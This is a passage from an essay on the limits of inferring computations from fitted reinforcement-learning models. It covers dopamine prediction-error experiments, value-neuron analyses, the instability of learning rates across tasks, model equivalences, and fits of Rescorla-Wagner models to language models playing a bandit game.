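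Only the prediction error meets all three conditions. The reward signal fails because a certain win and a certain loss produce different activity. The surprise signal fails because a win produces more activity than a loss in the first gamble but less in the second.

In 2010, Robb Rutledge, Dean, Caplin and Glimcher applied these conditions to scans of people playing gambles for money. Activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of the dopamine, met all of them, as did activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex. Activity in the anterior insula did not, so no prediction-error model could account for it. It seemed to have more to do with how striking an outcome was. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* (Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues, 2012) applied the same conditions to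 magnetic fields recorded outside the head, which show the timing of brain activity far more precisely than scans do, and also found a signal that met them.

Because the test can rule out every prediction-error model at once, passing it is stronger evidence than a good correlation. But a region could pass without affecting learning. For example, it might receive a copy of an error signal that drives learning in another region.

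### Creating a prediction error with a laser

In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) used an effect called blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in the 1960s, to test whether dopamine signals cause learning. Rats first learned that they could get sugar water from a port while a sound was playing. Then a lamp came on with the sound, and the rats got the same sugar water as before. When the researchers later tested the lamp alone, these rats showed less interest in the port than rats whose earlier training had used a different sound.

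The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains this by adding up the values of all the cues present. If the sound already has a value of 1 and the lamp 0, the rat expects 1 and receives 1. The prediction error is zero, so the lamp's value stays at zero however often sugar follows it. But if an experimenter could add an artificial error of 0.5, the lamp's value should rise to 0.15 in a rat with an alpha of 0.3.

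Steinberg and colleagues used a virus to make dopamine neurons sensitive to light, and implanted an optical fibre above them. While the rats were learning about the sound and lamp together, a one-second train of laser flashes made the neurons fire each time the sugar arrived. One control group had the same laser but no light-sensitive neurons, and another received the stimulation between trials. When the lamp first appeared alone, the rats stimulated during the reward spent more time at the port than either control group (p = 0.005 or less). The effect was short-lived, and over all three test trials the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

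In another experiment, the researchers replaced the sugar with plain water. Control rats soon lost interest in the sound, but rats kept responding if the researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons when the water arrived. The next day, without stimulation, these rats still reached the port faster than the controls, although they no longer spent more time there.

The stimulation might have made the sugar more enjoyable, which would itself have produced a real prediction error. To check, the researchers paired the stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water that the rats liked equally. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour.

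Only a computational realist has to predict what this kind of intervention will do. The experimenters altered the proposed error signal while keeping the cues and the reward the same, and the rats learned something they otherwise wouldn't have. Timing mattered in mice too. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* reports that learning depended on the dopamine signal for the prediction error, which came after the outcome, and not on the earlier signal for predicted value.

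It's less clear what the error signal changes. In the learning model, it changes an option's value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events went together, with and without rewards. The rats associated the cues with whatever came next, but the cues did not acquire value. A rat in Steinberg's experiment could likewise have learned that the lamp comes before sugar, rather than that the lamp is good, since it would visit the port in either case.

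### A rival account

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose that dopamine signals whether the cause of the current event is worth learning, rather than signaling prediction errors. When an animal receives something important, it looks back in memory for what might have caused it. Suppose a bell rings ten times and food always follows, but food also arrives thirty times without the bell. The bell predicts food 100% of the time, but it preceded only 25% of the food deliveries. The animal compares that 25% with how often the bell would precede food by chance.

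In simulations, this model reproduced the classic evidence for prediction errors, including blocking. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which the two theories predicted different results, and measured dopamine release in the mouse nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum.

The simplest test used mice that had never been in an experiment. Drops of sugar water arrived at random, on average every 12 seconds. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the dopamine response should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The causal theory predicts that the response will rise, and it rose in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need time to discover that they liked sugar. The response was also larger after a long wait than after a short one, although prediction error should be larger when a reward comes sooner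 than expected.

In another test, a sound came three seconds before the sugar. The dopamine response to the sound appeared long before the mice began licking in anticipation. When the researchers permanently extended the delay to nine seconds, the mice adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the sound didn't change significantly. Dopamine also didn't dip at the old three-second mark, when the expected sugar didn't come.

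Defenders of prediction errors reply that these predictions depend on how the model divides up time. For example, Jeong and colleagues added unexpected rewards between trials and found that the response to the cue fell. A temporal difference model predicts no change if it covers only the period between cue and reward, but it need not leave out the time between trials.

Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues tested this reply in an experiment published in 2025. They too gave mice extra rewards between trials, but for some mice a separate cue announced them. The response to the original cue fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but stayed the same when the separate cue announced them. This result conflicted with the causal model, but a temporal difference model could explain it if the model represented the time between trials suitably.

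Other results are harder to settle. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens can climb steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the original temporal difference model doesn't predict. Dudhabhate and Costa explain that the model can produce such ramps if value rises ever more steeply near the goal. The causal model can also produce them. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found ramps in mice only when the gaps between trials were short compared with the trials.

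Adjustments like these are legitimate, but they weaken the original evidence for realism. The match between dopamine and prediction error impressed people because a simple equation fitted the recordings. If researchers can choose how the animal represents time and how steeply value rises, the equation will fit many more patterns of activity. Dudhabhate and Costa add that dopamine neurons differ, and that the prediction-error pattern is clearest in those that project to the nucleus accumbens. They think the field is probably moving towards a new framework, in which the present theory will be either much improved or abandoned. One possibility is that dopamine signals errors in predicting what will happen next, including but not limited to reward.

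### The search for value neurons

A prediction error requires a prediction, so if the brain computes prediction errors, it should also represent something like the action value Q. Several prominent studies reported that 10 to 40% of neurons in the striatum encode the value of a particular action. The researchers looked for neurons whose firing correlated with exactly one of the action values in a model fitted to the animal's choices.

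Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that this method finds value neurons where there are none. They compared recordings of 89 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex, made in an unrelated experiment, with values from a simulated learning task. The standard analysis classified 36% of the neurons as value neurons. It also classified 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as value neurons, although the rats could not have been making choices.

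Values change slowly over a session, and so does the firing of many neurons. Any two things that drift slowly are likely to correlate over a limited period, as the price of bread and a child's height do. The standard statistical test treats each trial as independent evidence, so it greatly exaggerates the significance of the correlation. In simulations, it identified 42% of neurons whose firing wandered at random as encoding a value, the same percentage as for neurons that did encode one. Collecting more trials does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

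Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose comparing each neuron's activity with the values from its own session and with those from many other sessions. A real value neuron should match its own session better. When they applied this test to earlier recordings from rats, the proportion of neurons classified as value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. In simulations, the stricter test found only 29% of real value neurons, but it would probably still have detected a large population.

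Even a neuron that passes may encode something else. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that stores no values, only a single preference W for one action over the other. It chooses action 1 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−W))

and after each trial it changes W by

alpha × (2r − 1) × (a − P)

where a is 1 if it chose action 1 and 0 otherwise. The reward r is 1 or 0, so the middle term is +1 after a win and −1 after a loss. With W at zero and alpha at 0.17, a win on action 1 raises W by 0.085 and the probability of choosing that action again from 50% to about 52%. A loss lowers it to about 48%. The learner comes to prefer the better action without ever estimating how much either one pays. Yet when the simulation included neurons that encoded only P, the standard method classified 38% of them as value neurons.

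Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) argue more broadly against the idea that the brain computes economic values, meaning numbers that put every option on a common scale. In their view, animals and people could learn directly what to do, or use simple rules to compare options, and much of the evidence for value neurons fits these alternatives.

Some evidence for action values has survived. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, applied several stricter tests to recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus, and concluded that slow drift could not fully explain the value signals. They also found these signals mixed with signals for other aspects of the decision. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* went beyond correlation by stimulating dopamine neurons in eight mice and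 recording 5,109 units in the striatum. It concluded that the stimulation was enough to create action value signals in some of those units. If that holds up, it is evidence that an error signal changes a value signal, as the learning rule requires. But the values came from a model fitted to the animals' choices, so the preference learner remains a possible alternative.

### One person, three learning rates

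Dopamine bursts and value neurons don't show that a fitted learning rate (alpha) measures anything in the brain. If alpha is a stable feature of a person, it should be similar across the tasks that person does. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* with 291 people aged 8 to 30, who each completed three learning tasks in one session.

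In the first task, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, but a correct choice earned a reward only 70% of the time. In the second, one of two boxes sometimes contained a gold coin, and the correct box changed without warning. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture. The number of pictures varied from two to five, and the feedback was always accurate. The researchers found the best model for each task, allowing separate learning rates after good and bad outcomes.

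| Task | Average learning rate after a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 0.22 | fixed at 0 |
| Boxes | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Pictures | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The estimates differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. People's rankings carried over a little better. Participants who learned quickly from good outcomes in the butterfly task tended to do so in the other two tasks, though the relationship was weak, and there was no relationship between the box and picture tasks. Learning rates for bad outcomes fell until the early teens in the box task but rose with age in the picture task. The randomness of people's choices, which inverse temperature measures, was somewhat more consistent across tasks.

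Noisy estimates could produce results like these even if everyone had a fixed learning rate. The researchers therefore simulated players who kept the same parameters in all three tasks and analysed their choices in the same way. The simulated players' estimated parameters carried over between tasks. For most parameters and pairs of tasks, the human estimates were significantly less consistent.

A realist could reply that people adjust how fast they learn. A high learning rate makes sense when the correct box keeps changing, and a spring's stiffness is real even though it changes with temperature. This is a reasonable defence of alpha as the strength of some process at the time. But a realist who makes it can no longer claim that 0.77 describes the person, and needs independent evidence of the process, because the process might be different in each task. The model for the picture task also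 included working memory, which people use to keep a phone number in mind. Attributing some of the learning to memory could leave less for alpha to explain.

### Learning without a running value

Anne Collins, who helped develop the picture task, has since proposed that people may complete it without the learning rule. With only two pictures, people can remember the right buttons after seeing each picture once or twice. With more pictures, they learn more slowly, which researchers had attributed to learning from prediction errors. If so, a wrong answer should lower the value of the button and make people less likely to press it again. Collins found that when there were many pictures, people repeated their mistakes more than a prediction-error model predicts.

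Collins instead combines working memory with habit. The habit process strengthens the link between a picture and whichever button the person pressed, whether or not the answer was correct. Working memory guides people towards correct answers, so they repeat those most often and those become habits. Together, the two processes look like gradual learning from reward, although the slow habit process does not use reward.

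In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) tested the learning rule more generally. They had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options, each worth between 1 and 100 points, with values that drifted over 150 trials, and collected 617,871 usable choices. They replaced parts of the learning model with small neural networks, which could take on almost any mathematical form, and trained them to predict people's choices. They tested every model on people whose data had not been used to fit it, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

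| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Best conventional learning model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, but any updating rule | 60.8% |
| Also takes the other options' values into account | 65.4% |
| Separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3% |

The second row supports the learning rule. The network could have learned any way of combining the old value and the new reward, and it learned one very close to the usual equation. The equation is about as good as any rule that stores one number per option and updates it from the latest reward. But the last two rows show that no rule of that kind can predict these choices as well as a model with a richer memory.

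One pattern in the choices shows why. Suppose an option pays 40 points and then 60, or 80 points and then 60. With a starting value of 50 and an alpha of 0.3, the learning rule ends at about 51 after the rise and 59 after the fall, so it predicts that people will be more likely to stay after the fall. People were more likely to stay after the rise, as if they expected the improvement to continue.

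The memory model in the fourth row turns each reward directly into a new value instead of subtracting an old value from the reward. How it does this depends on its memory of earlier rewards. Parts of this memory track the last few outcomes, and others track the whole session. One part also predicted how quickly people responded, although the researchers had not trained the model on response times. Jarecki and colleagues ask for this sort of extra prediction from a process model.

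This model is also fitted to choices, so its fit gives no more reason to think its memory is in people's heads than there was for Q. Eckstein and colleagues also fitted one model to everybody, and acknowledge that some of its advantage might come from distinguishing different kinds of people rather than from describing how each person learns. The best structure may also depend on the task. *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* used games where the better option switches, and the most accurate hybrid for people and other primates still updated values, but in a way that depended on context.

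### Which parts have earned a realist reading

Prediction error has the best claim to a realist reading. Dopamine neurons respond to surprising, expected and missing rewards as a prediction error signal should, and artificially activating them in rats produces learning that would not otherwise happen. The activation result is the strongest evidence, because the rats would not have learned if the neurons' activity only correlated with prediction errors. But the evidence supports some kind of error signal in one dopamine pathway, not specifically the difference between a reward and the expected reward, Q.

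The case for value is weaker, since many of the neurons that seemed to encode it may instead have had drifting activity or encoded a preference. Inverse temperature is partly consistent across tasks, which is evidence for a pattern in behaviour but not for a mechanism that produces it.

A realist reading of a fitted learning rate is not yet justified. To measure the learning rate, alpha, in a brain, researchers would have to record an error signal and the change in value that follows it, put both on the same scale, and compare their ratio with the alpha fitted to the same animal's choices. That requires a reliable value signal, which has been the hardest part of the model to find.

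Evidence for one quantity also doesn't carry over to every use of the equation. A rat may learn about sugar from prediction errors, while a person choosing among four buttons relies on memories of recent payoffs. Researchers who find features resembling prediction errors in a language model would have to show that those features affect what the model does next.

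## Why a good fit leaves the computation open

Most papers that report a learning rate rely only on choice data. No amount of choice data can show that the participant computed a prediction error, because the learning rule is algebraically equivalent to a formula with no prediction errors in it.

### One equation, two procedures

In its rearranged form, the learning rule is

new Q = alpha × r + (1 − alpha) × Q

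The Q on the right is the result of the previous update, so we can replace it with the formula that produced it. That formula contains a still older Q, which we can replace in the same way, and so on back to the start of the session. After n rewards from the same machine, we have

Q = alpha × (latest reward) + alpha(1 − alpha) × (the one before) + alpha(1 − alpha)² × (the one before that) + ... + (1 − alpha)^n × (starting value)

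This is a weighted sum of past rewards, plus whatever remains of the starting value. The weights always add up to 1.

Suppose a machine starts with a value of 0.5, alpha is 0.3, and the machine pays 1, then 0, then 1. A player who stores a value and corrects it goes through these steps:

| Reward | Prediction error | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0 | −0.65 | 0.455 |
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.6185 |

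A player who has written down the three rewards can instead calculate 0.3 × 1 + 0.21 × 0 + 0.147 × 1 + 0.343 × 0.5, which is also 0.6185.

This second player never compares a reward with an expectation. But if both players put their result through the softmax rule, they choose each machine with the same probability. This holds for any sequence of rewards, any alpha and any starting value, so we could not tell the players apart even from ten million choices. The usual statistical methods for choosing between models can't help either, because they weigh fit against complexity, and here both the fit and the number of parameters are identical.

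*Choice history effects in mice and humans improve reward harvesting efficiency* sets out this derivation, which it credits to Katahira, and uses it to connect learning models with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that can predict a choice between two options from a weighted sum of earlier events. The two match only if the learning model also lets the value of the option not chosen fade, and if there are enough trials for the starting value to stop mattering. With alpha at 0.3, the starting value has a weight of less than 0.001 after 20 trials.

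A third procedure can also fit the same choices. In *Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making*, Beron, Neufeld and colleagues (2022) had thirsty mice choose between two ports that delivered water with changing probabilities. They described the choices with a logistic regression, a reinforcement learning model, and a model that infers which port is currently better but tends to repeat its last choice. They showed that the three models were mathematically equivalent, and all of them described the choices accurately. So a mouse might have been weighing up past events, updating an estimate of value, or inferring which port was better.

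### Why this matters for a transformer

People have trouble remembering a hundred results, which is some reason to think they keep a running value instead. But a transformer has the whole list in its prompt. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, contrast transformers, which can access past tokens directly, with state-space models, which compress the past into a running state. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) likewise suggests thinking of a transformer's past experiences as stored memories that it retrieves when it has to choose.

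Attention could even compute the weighted sum in a single step. It gives each earlier item a score and turns the scores into weights with the softmax formula. Suppose the prompt lists 20 visits to Planet X, and the score drops by 0.357 with each visit further back. The latest visit then gets a weight of 0.300 and, since exp(−0.357) is about 0.7, each earlier visit gets about 0.7 times the weight of the next one. Summing the rewards with these weights gives Q almost exactly, without computing a prediction error.

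This shows that a transformer could work this way, but not that any language model does. Timing would not reveal whether a language model rereads the list or keeps a running value. A person rereading a notebook would slow down as the list grew. A standard transformer also takes longer over a longer prompt, but for a prompt of a given length it performs the same number of operations whichever procedure its weights carry out.

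The way old results fade is only a weak clue to the underlying computation. Arda and colleagues trained small, single-layer transformers and Mamba-2 networks, a type of state-space model, on two estimation tasks. The best estimate gave all past observations equal weight in one task, while in the other the weights faded exponentially, as they do in the learning rule. The transformers tended to learn flatter weights, and Mamba-2 tended to learn fading ones. On the fading task, the transformer's excess error over the best possible predictor was 4.3 times Mamba-2's. On the flat task, Mamba-2's was 1.9 times the transformer's. But both gaps largely closed when Arda and colleagues started each network from settings that favoured the pattern it tended not to learn. Each design could closely approximate either pattern, so a record of choices that fits the learning rule does not imply a running state.

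### The unit of value

Once we have assumed the learning model, alpha has a definite value in theory whatever the unit of reward, but beta depends on the unit. In the planet game, a successful visit pays 100 coins. One researcher might enter this as a reward of 1, find that the planets are worth 0.65 and 0.5, and report a beta of 5. Another might enter it as 100, get values of 65 and 50, and report a beta of 0.05. Beta times the difference in value is 0.75 in both cases, so multiplying all the values by 100 and dividing beta by 100 leaves every choice in the session as probable as before. A reader who compared the two papers without checking the units might conclude that the second participant chose almost at random.

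Converting between coins and points is easy, but nobody knows what a coin is worth to the participant. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* represents this with another parameter, gamma, which multiplies each reward before the participant learns from it:

new Q = Q + alpha × (gamma × r − Q)

If gamma doubles, all the values double, and halving beta cancels the effect, so the choices determine only the product of beta and gamma. (The paper calls this a ratio, but its learning rule makes it a product.) Researchers normally set gamma to 1 for everyone, often without mentioning it. This arbitrary choice, called a scaling constraint, lets the software estimate a single value for each remaining parameter.

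The choice can affect a study's conclusions. Suppose people with depression have a lower fitted beta than other people. They may choose more erratically, or they may care less about winning points. These are different claims about depression, but the model fits equally well whichever is true. A researcher can't defend setting gamma to 1 by citing the model's good fit, because the model would fit exactly as well with beta set to 1 and gamma left free.

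Leendert van Maanen and Steven Miletić, who wrote the paper, demonstrated the problem on their own data. They had studied whether people who are good at reproducing time intervals also make quick decisions differently. Their model assumed that evidence for each answer builds up until one answer reaches a threshold. Under the original scaling constraint, better timers had higher thresholds. When they instead fixed the threshold at 1 for everyone, better timers seemed to gather evidence for the wrong answer more slowly. The two results are compatible because each describes a ratio between parameters. But if they had reported only one result, their account of the mind would probably have depended on which one they chose.

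### Fruit flies and other minds

Some philosophers think a good fit can nonetheless be strong evidence about the mind. Carrie Figdor, in *2. The Evidence*, a blog post about her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, argues that mathematical models let us recognise psychological capacities in creatures that seem nothing like us. Scientists constantly try models in new areas, and they do not control whether the data fit. If a model of a cognitive capacity does fit, Figdor considers that "strong, if prima facie, evidence" that the new creature has the capacity.

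Figdor's main example is the drift-diffusion model of quick decisions between two options, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. In this model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one of the answers. Raising the threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate. Psychologists developed the model to explain human choices and response times, but it also fits those of fruit flies. She concludes that fruit flies probably make decisions too.

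Figdor compares this with a familiar argument about other people. I know that my mental states cause my behaviour, and I see other people behaving as I do. The best explanation is that they have mental states too. She thinks anyone who accepts this reasoning should also accept it when a model replaces casual observation. Because the model does not depend on whether a creature looks or acts like us in ordinary life, it can also correct our prejudices. She has confined her claims to living things, but a similar argument could start from a learning model that fits both students and chatbots.

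Another of Figdor's examples, the Lotka-Volterra equations, suggests a difficulty. The equations describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall together, and researchers have also applied them to wages and jobs. The shared equations show that the two quantities in each pair push each other up and down in a similar way, but nobody concludes that the same process links wages and jobs as links predators and prey. Figdor adds that a model establishes "at least structural similarity" and should prompt research into how deep the similarity goes. That weaker claim is hard to dispute, but it does not show that the fly and the student share a psychological process.

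### Gamboa's reply

In *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, Gamboa (2023) restates the argument as the general principle that quantitative similarity in behaviour is strong evidence that two systems share specific psychological processes. Two systems are quantitatively similar if the same model fits both on the same kind of task.

The principle fails for models that only redescribe behaviour. A paramorphic weighted sum can predict a clinician's judgments without describing how the clinician reached them, so a good fit of the same sum to a second clinician does not show that the two think alike. Gamboa argues that they need not share any process, even an unidentified one, because many different processes can produce the same behaviour.

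A defender of the principle could restrict it to process models, but Gamboa thinks philosophers have not explained how to identify them. If process models are those that describe mechanisms, which models qualify may depend on who is using them, and some psychologists have treated weighted sums as descriptions of real thinking. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as explaining behaviour, so defining process models as those that explain it would not settle which models qualify. Gamboa therefore adopts the definition by Jarecki and colleagues, which requires a process model to make a separate, testable prediction about an intermediate stage.

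The drift-diffusion model qualifies because it predicts both choices and response times. A Bayesian model of the same decisions also qualifies. In the Bayesian model, the observer expects each kind of stimulus to look a certain way, compares each new glimpse with those expectations, and updates the probability that the dots are moving left or right. The observer decides when either probability is high enough.

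Bitzer, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptual decision making*, proved that the basic drift-diffusion model and a Bayesian model of this kind are equivalent. The Bayesian observer starts with even odds. Suppose the first glimpse is twice as likely if the dots are moving left as if they are moving right. The odds of left become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If the next is one and a half times as likely if they are moving left, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. An observer who needs to be 70% sure will now choose left.

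Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the running total in the drift-diffusion model starts at 0, rises to 0.69 after the first glimpse and reaches 1.10 after the second. A probability of 70% corresponds to a threshold of 0.85 on this scale, so this model also chooses left after the second glimpse. Bitzer and colleagues derived equations that translate the parameters of either model into those of the other. The Bayesian model has seven parameters and the drift-diffusion model three, so translating from the drift-diffusion model to the Bayesian one needs some extra assumptions. In *A Bayesian Reformulation of the Extended Drift-Diffusion Model in Perceptual Decision Making*, Fard, Park and colleagues (2017) extended the approach to a version of the drift-diffusion model in which some parameters vary from trial to trial, and found that the predictions were qualitatively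 equivalent.

The drift-diffusion model and the Bayesian model are partly two notations for one process, since the running total in the first is the logarithm of the odds in the second. But in the Bayesian model the observer also has expectations about what the stimuli look like, whereas the drift-diffusion model takes the evidence as given. This difference could become testable with more complicated stimuli, but in the standard experiment, a perfect fit to both choices and response times would not show whether a person or a fly has such expectations.

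Recording from the brain might not fully settle the question either. Bitzer and colleagues considered three quantities that the Bayesian observer might track: the probability of each answer, its logarithm, and the logarithm of the odds. All three lead to the same choices at the same times. In simulations based on a real experiment with pictures of faces and cars, the three signals were indistinguishable up to the moment of decision, once the researchers had adjusted for their unknown scale. People decide before enough evidence accumulates for the signals to diverge, which would happen because a probability levels off at 1 while the log odds can grow forever. Bitzer and colleagues suggest getting people to wait until they are much more certain, which should separate the signals.

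### Practical underdetermination

Gamboa calls the problem with fitted models practical underdetermination, meaning that the evidence we have at present is not enough to choose between theories. This is more limited than the argument some philosophers make against scientific realism in general, that no evidence or reasoning could ever be enough to choose between certain rival theories. Gamboa does not conclude that we can never know how a mind works. A realist can accept practical underdetermination, because fit is only one kind of evidence.

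We can never tell the two slot-machine players apart by their choices in an ordinary game, because the two formulas are identical. But one of them has a notebook, and anyone who looks at her desk can see it. The identical formulas limit only what we can learn from choices, and they give us no reason to doubt that there is a fact about how each of them plays.

The most useful additional evidence depends on the system. Gamboa suggests that similar mechanisms may be a good guide to shared cognition in other mammals but a misleading one in distant relatives, which could have evolved different ways of doing the same thing. A transformer is more distant from us than a fruit fly is, so it could compute prediction errors without having anything like a dopamine neuron. But its internal states are much easier to read and alter than an animal's, so testing which computation it performs is unusually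 practical.

### Swapping the rewards

If two models do make different predictions, the more accurate one seems like the better guide to how the participants chose. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested this on simulated participants whose decision procedure was known exactly. The fitted model was a language model that learned to predict these participants' choices.

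One task was a restless bandit, with four options whose average rewards drifted over 200 trials. The simulated participants combined the Rescorla-Wagner learning rule with a tendency to repeat or avoid their last choice. Xie varied the balance between the two. At one extreme, the participants followed learned values alone, picking the option with the highest value 92.5% of the time.

Xie then trained several predictors on these choices, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA. For comparison, Xie fitted the ordinary learning model with one alpha and one beta for all participants. Each predictor forecast the last 50 choices of 250 new participants. To see how much a predictor relied on rewards, Xie replaced each participant's past rewards with another participant's, left the choices as they were, and measured how much worse the predictions became. Xie made the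 same swap in the program that had generated the choices to find out how much worse the predictions should become.

When only rewards and chance influenced the participants' choices, the swap raised the generator's average negative log likelihood by 2.067 nats per choice, and the probability it gave to a typical choice fell from about 70% to 9%. LLaMA's rose by only 0.194 nats, and the probability it gave to a typical choice fell from about 68% to 56%. Anyone who took LLaMA as a guide to the participants would have wrongly concluded that rewards had little influence on them.

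LLaMA could predict well because choices partly reflect the rewards that caused them. A participant who has picked option C eight times in a row has probably been earning well there, so a predictor can guess that they will stay without using the rewards. When Xie trained LLaMA without rewards, its loss rose only from 0.392 to 0.475, far below the 1.386 for random guessing among four options.

The Rescorla-Wagner model made worse predictions than LLaMA but reacted to the swap more like the generator. To measure this, Xie compared how much the swap changed each model's choice probabilities with how much it changed the generator's. All the numbers in the table come from participants guided only by rewards, and lower numbers are better.

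| Predictor | Restless task: prediction loss | Restless task: response error | Spatial task: prediction loss | Spatial task: response error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.392 | 0.539 | 1.946 | 0.368 |
| Rescorla-Wagner | 0.556 | 0.407 | 2.182 | 0.487 |

In the spatial task, participants searched a grid of 25 squares, where nearby squares gave similar rewards. LLaMA now did better on both measures. The generator for this task used a reward from one square to estimate the value of its neighbours, which the Rescorla-Wagner model can't do. But in the restless task, the Rescorla-Wagner model and the generator share a learning rule, which may be why the model reacted so much like the generator. So we can't assume that simple models or accurate ones are more faithful to the process.

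The LLaMA results come from a single training run per condition, and the size of the effect depends on the kind of swap. When Xie replaced every reward with 50 instead of using another participant's rewards, even the generator's loss rose only about half as much. Reacting correctly to a swap is also still input-output behavior, and the player with the notebook and the player with the running value would react to Xie's swap in the same way.

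Xie also found that fitting the right model does not always recover the right parameters. Xie fitted the generator's own equations to the first 150 choices of each simulated participant in the restless task. In 85% to 97% of participants, depending on the condition, two or more parameter combinations tied exactly for the best fit. Ties were common because the generator's predictions depend only on which option is best, not on how much better it is, so a small change in the learning rate often leaves them unchanged. With the softmax rule, exact ties should be rare, but several learning rates can still fit almost equally well.

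### How much should a good fit change our minds?

A good fit can be evidence that a system performs a computation and still make that only slightly more probable. Imagine 1,000 systems that play the slot machines, of which 200 compute a prediction error. Before seeing any data, we should be 20% confident that a system picked at random computes one. Suppose that the learning model fits 95% of the systems that do and 80% of those that don't, because other procedures, such as rereading a list, produce similar choices.

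The model will then fit 190 of the 200 systems that compute a prediction error and 640 of the 800 that don't. If we learn that the model fits our system, our confidence that the system computes a prediction error should rise from 20% to about 23% (190 out of 830).

Suppose a different test is positive for 80% of the systems that compute a prediction error and only 10% of the others. The test could be an intervention on the internal state that seems to hold the value of machine A. Some systems that compute a prediction error would fail because researchers altered the wrong state, and some of the others would pass by luck. The test would be positive for 160 systems that compute a prediction error and 80 that don't, so a positive result should raise our confidence that a system computes one to about 67%.

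The second test is more informative, even though systems that compute a prediction error pass it less often, because the ratio between the two percentages is 8 for this test and about 1.2 for the fit. For two procedures that produce exactly the same choices, such as updating a value and computing the weighted sum, the ratio is 1, so a good fit should not change our confidence in one over the other.

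We would learn more from a bad fit than from a good one. In this example, the learning model fails to fit 10 of the systems that compute a prediction error and 160 of the others, so a failure should lower our confidence that a system computes one from 20% to about 6%. Researchers can make a good fit more informative by designing a game in which the rival procedures lead to different choices. If the model then fitted only 40% of the systems that don't compute a prediction error, a good fit would raise our confidence to 37%. Repeating the original game would help much less, because a system that rereads its list and fits the model once will probably fit it again.

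## What researchers found when they fitted these models to language models

A cognitive model that fits well should at least describe a language model's choices, even though the fit doesn't establish how the language model computes them. Some published fits to language models don't describe the choices accurately.

### Stubborn space explorers

Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 each play their planet game under every combination of four sampling settings and two sets of odds, with 200 games of 100 trials per combination. Either each planet gave a reward on 25% of visits, or Planet X gave one on 75% and Planet Y on 25%.

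The language models strongly tended to repeat their choices even when they weren't rewarded, and they almost always chose X first. With equal odds and the strictest sampling, DeepSeek switched planets after only 3% of its unrewarded visits, and in 97% of its games it spent at least 80 of the 100 trials on one planet.

Wang and colleagues then fitted the Rescorla-Wagner and softmax rules with a hierarchical method, which estimates an alpha and a beta for every game but pulls the estimates towards a group average. Both planets started with a value of zero, and beta could not exceed 5. The group averages for alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.22 when the odds were equal and from 0.17 to 0.33 when X was better. Beta was just below 5 in almost every case. The one large exception was Gemini, whose beta fell to 0.93 at the highest sampling temperature when X was better.

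Wang and colleagues checked reliability with an intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when consistent differences account for most of the variation in the estimates and near 0 when they account for almost none. They describe alpha as highly reliable, but with equal odds the correlation for beta was about zero. They attribute this to the ceiling, not to noisy estimates. Similarly, a bathroom scale that stops at 100 kilograms can't measure differences among heavier people because it gives them all the same weight.

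They nonetheless write that the ceiling reflects "genuine over-determinism" in the language models' choices. The choices were certainly close to deterministic, but capping beta at 5 also distorts the fit. A planet that gives a reward a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25, while a planet the player never visits keeps its value of zero. With beta at 5, the softmax rule chooses the first planet with a probability of only 78%. To match a player who stays there 97% of the time, beta would have to be about 14.

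Because beta can't rise any further, alpha has to account for some of the stubbornness. Suppose a player ignores the coins and visits X on all 100 trials. In this model, a player prefers X only when X has the higher value. If alpha is too low, that value rises from zero too slowly, and if alpha is too high, it falls too far after a few failed visits. On average, the best fit is an alpha of roughly 0.14 when the odds are equal and 0.23 when X is better. Both numbers fall within the ranges Wang and colleagues report, even though this player has learned nothing.

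The language models responded to the coins at least a little. DeepSeek nearly always started on X, yet when the odds were equal, about half its visits were to Y, so the early results probably influenced its later choices. But the fitted alphas can't show how fast DeepSeek learned until someone compares the learning model with one that tends to repeat its last choice. Wang and colleagues suggest adding such a tendency in future work, and concede that the ceiling might come from a misspecified model.

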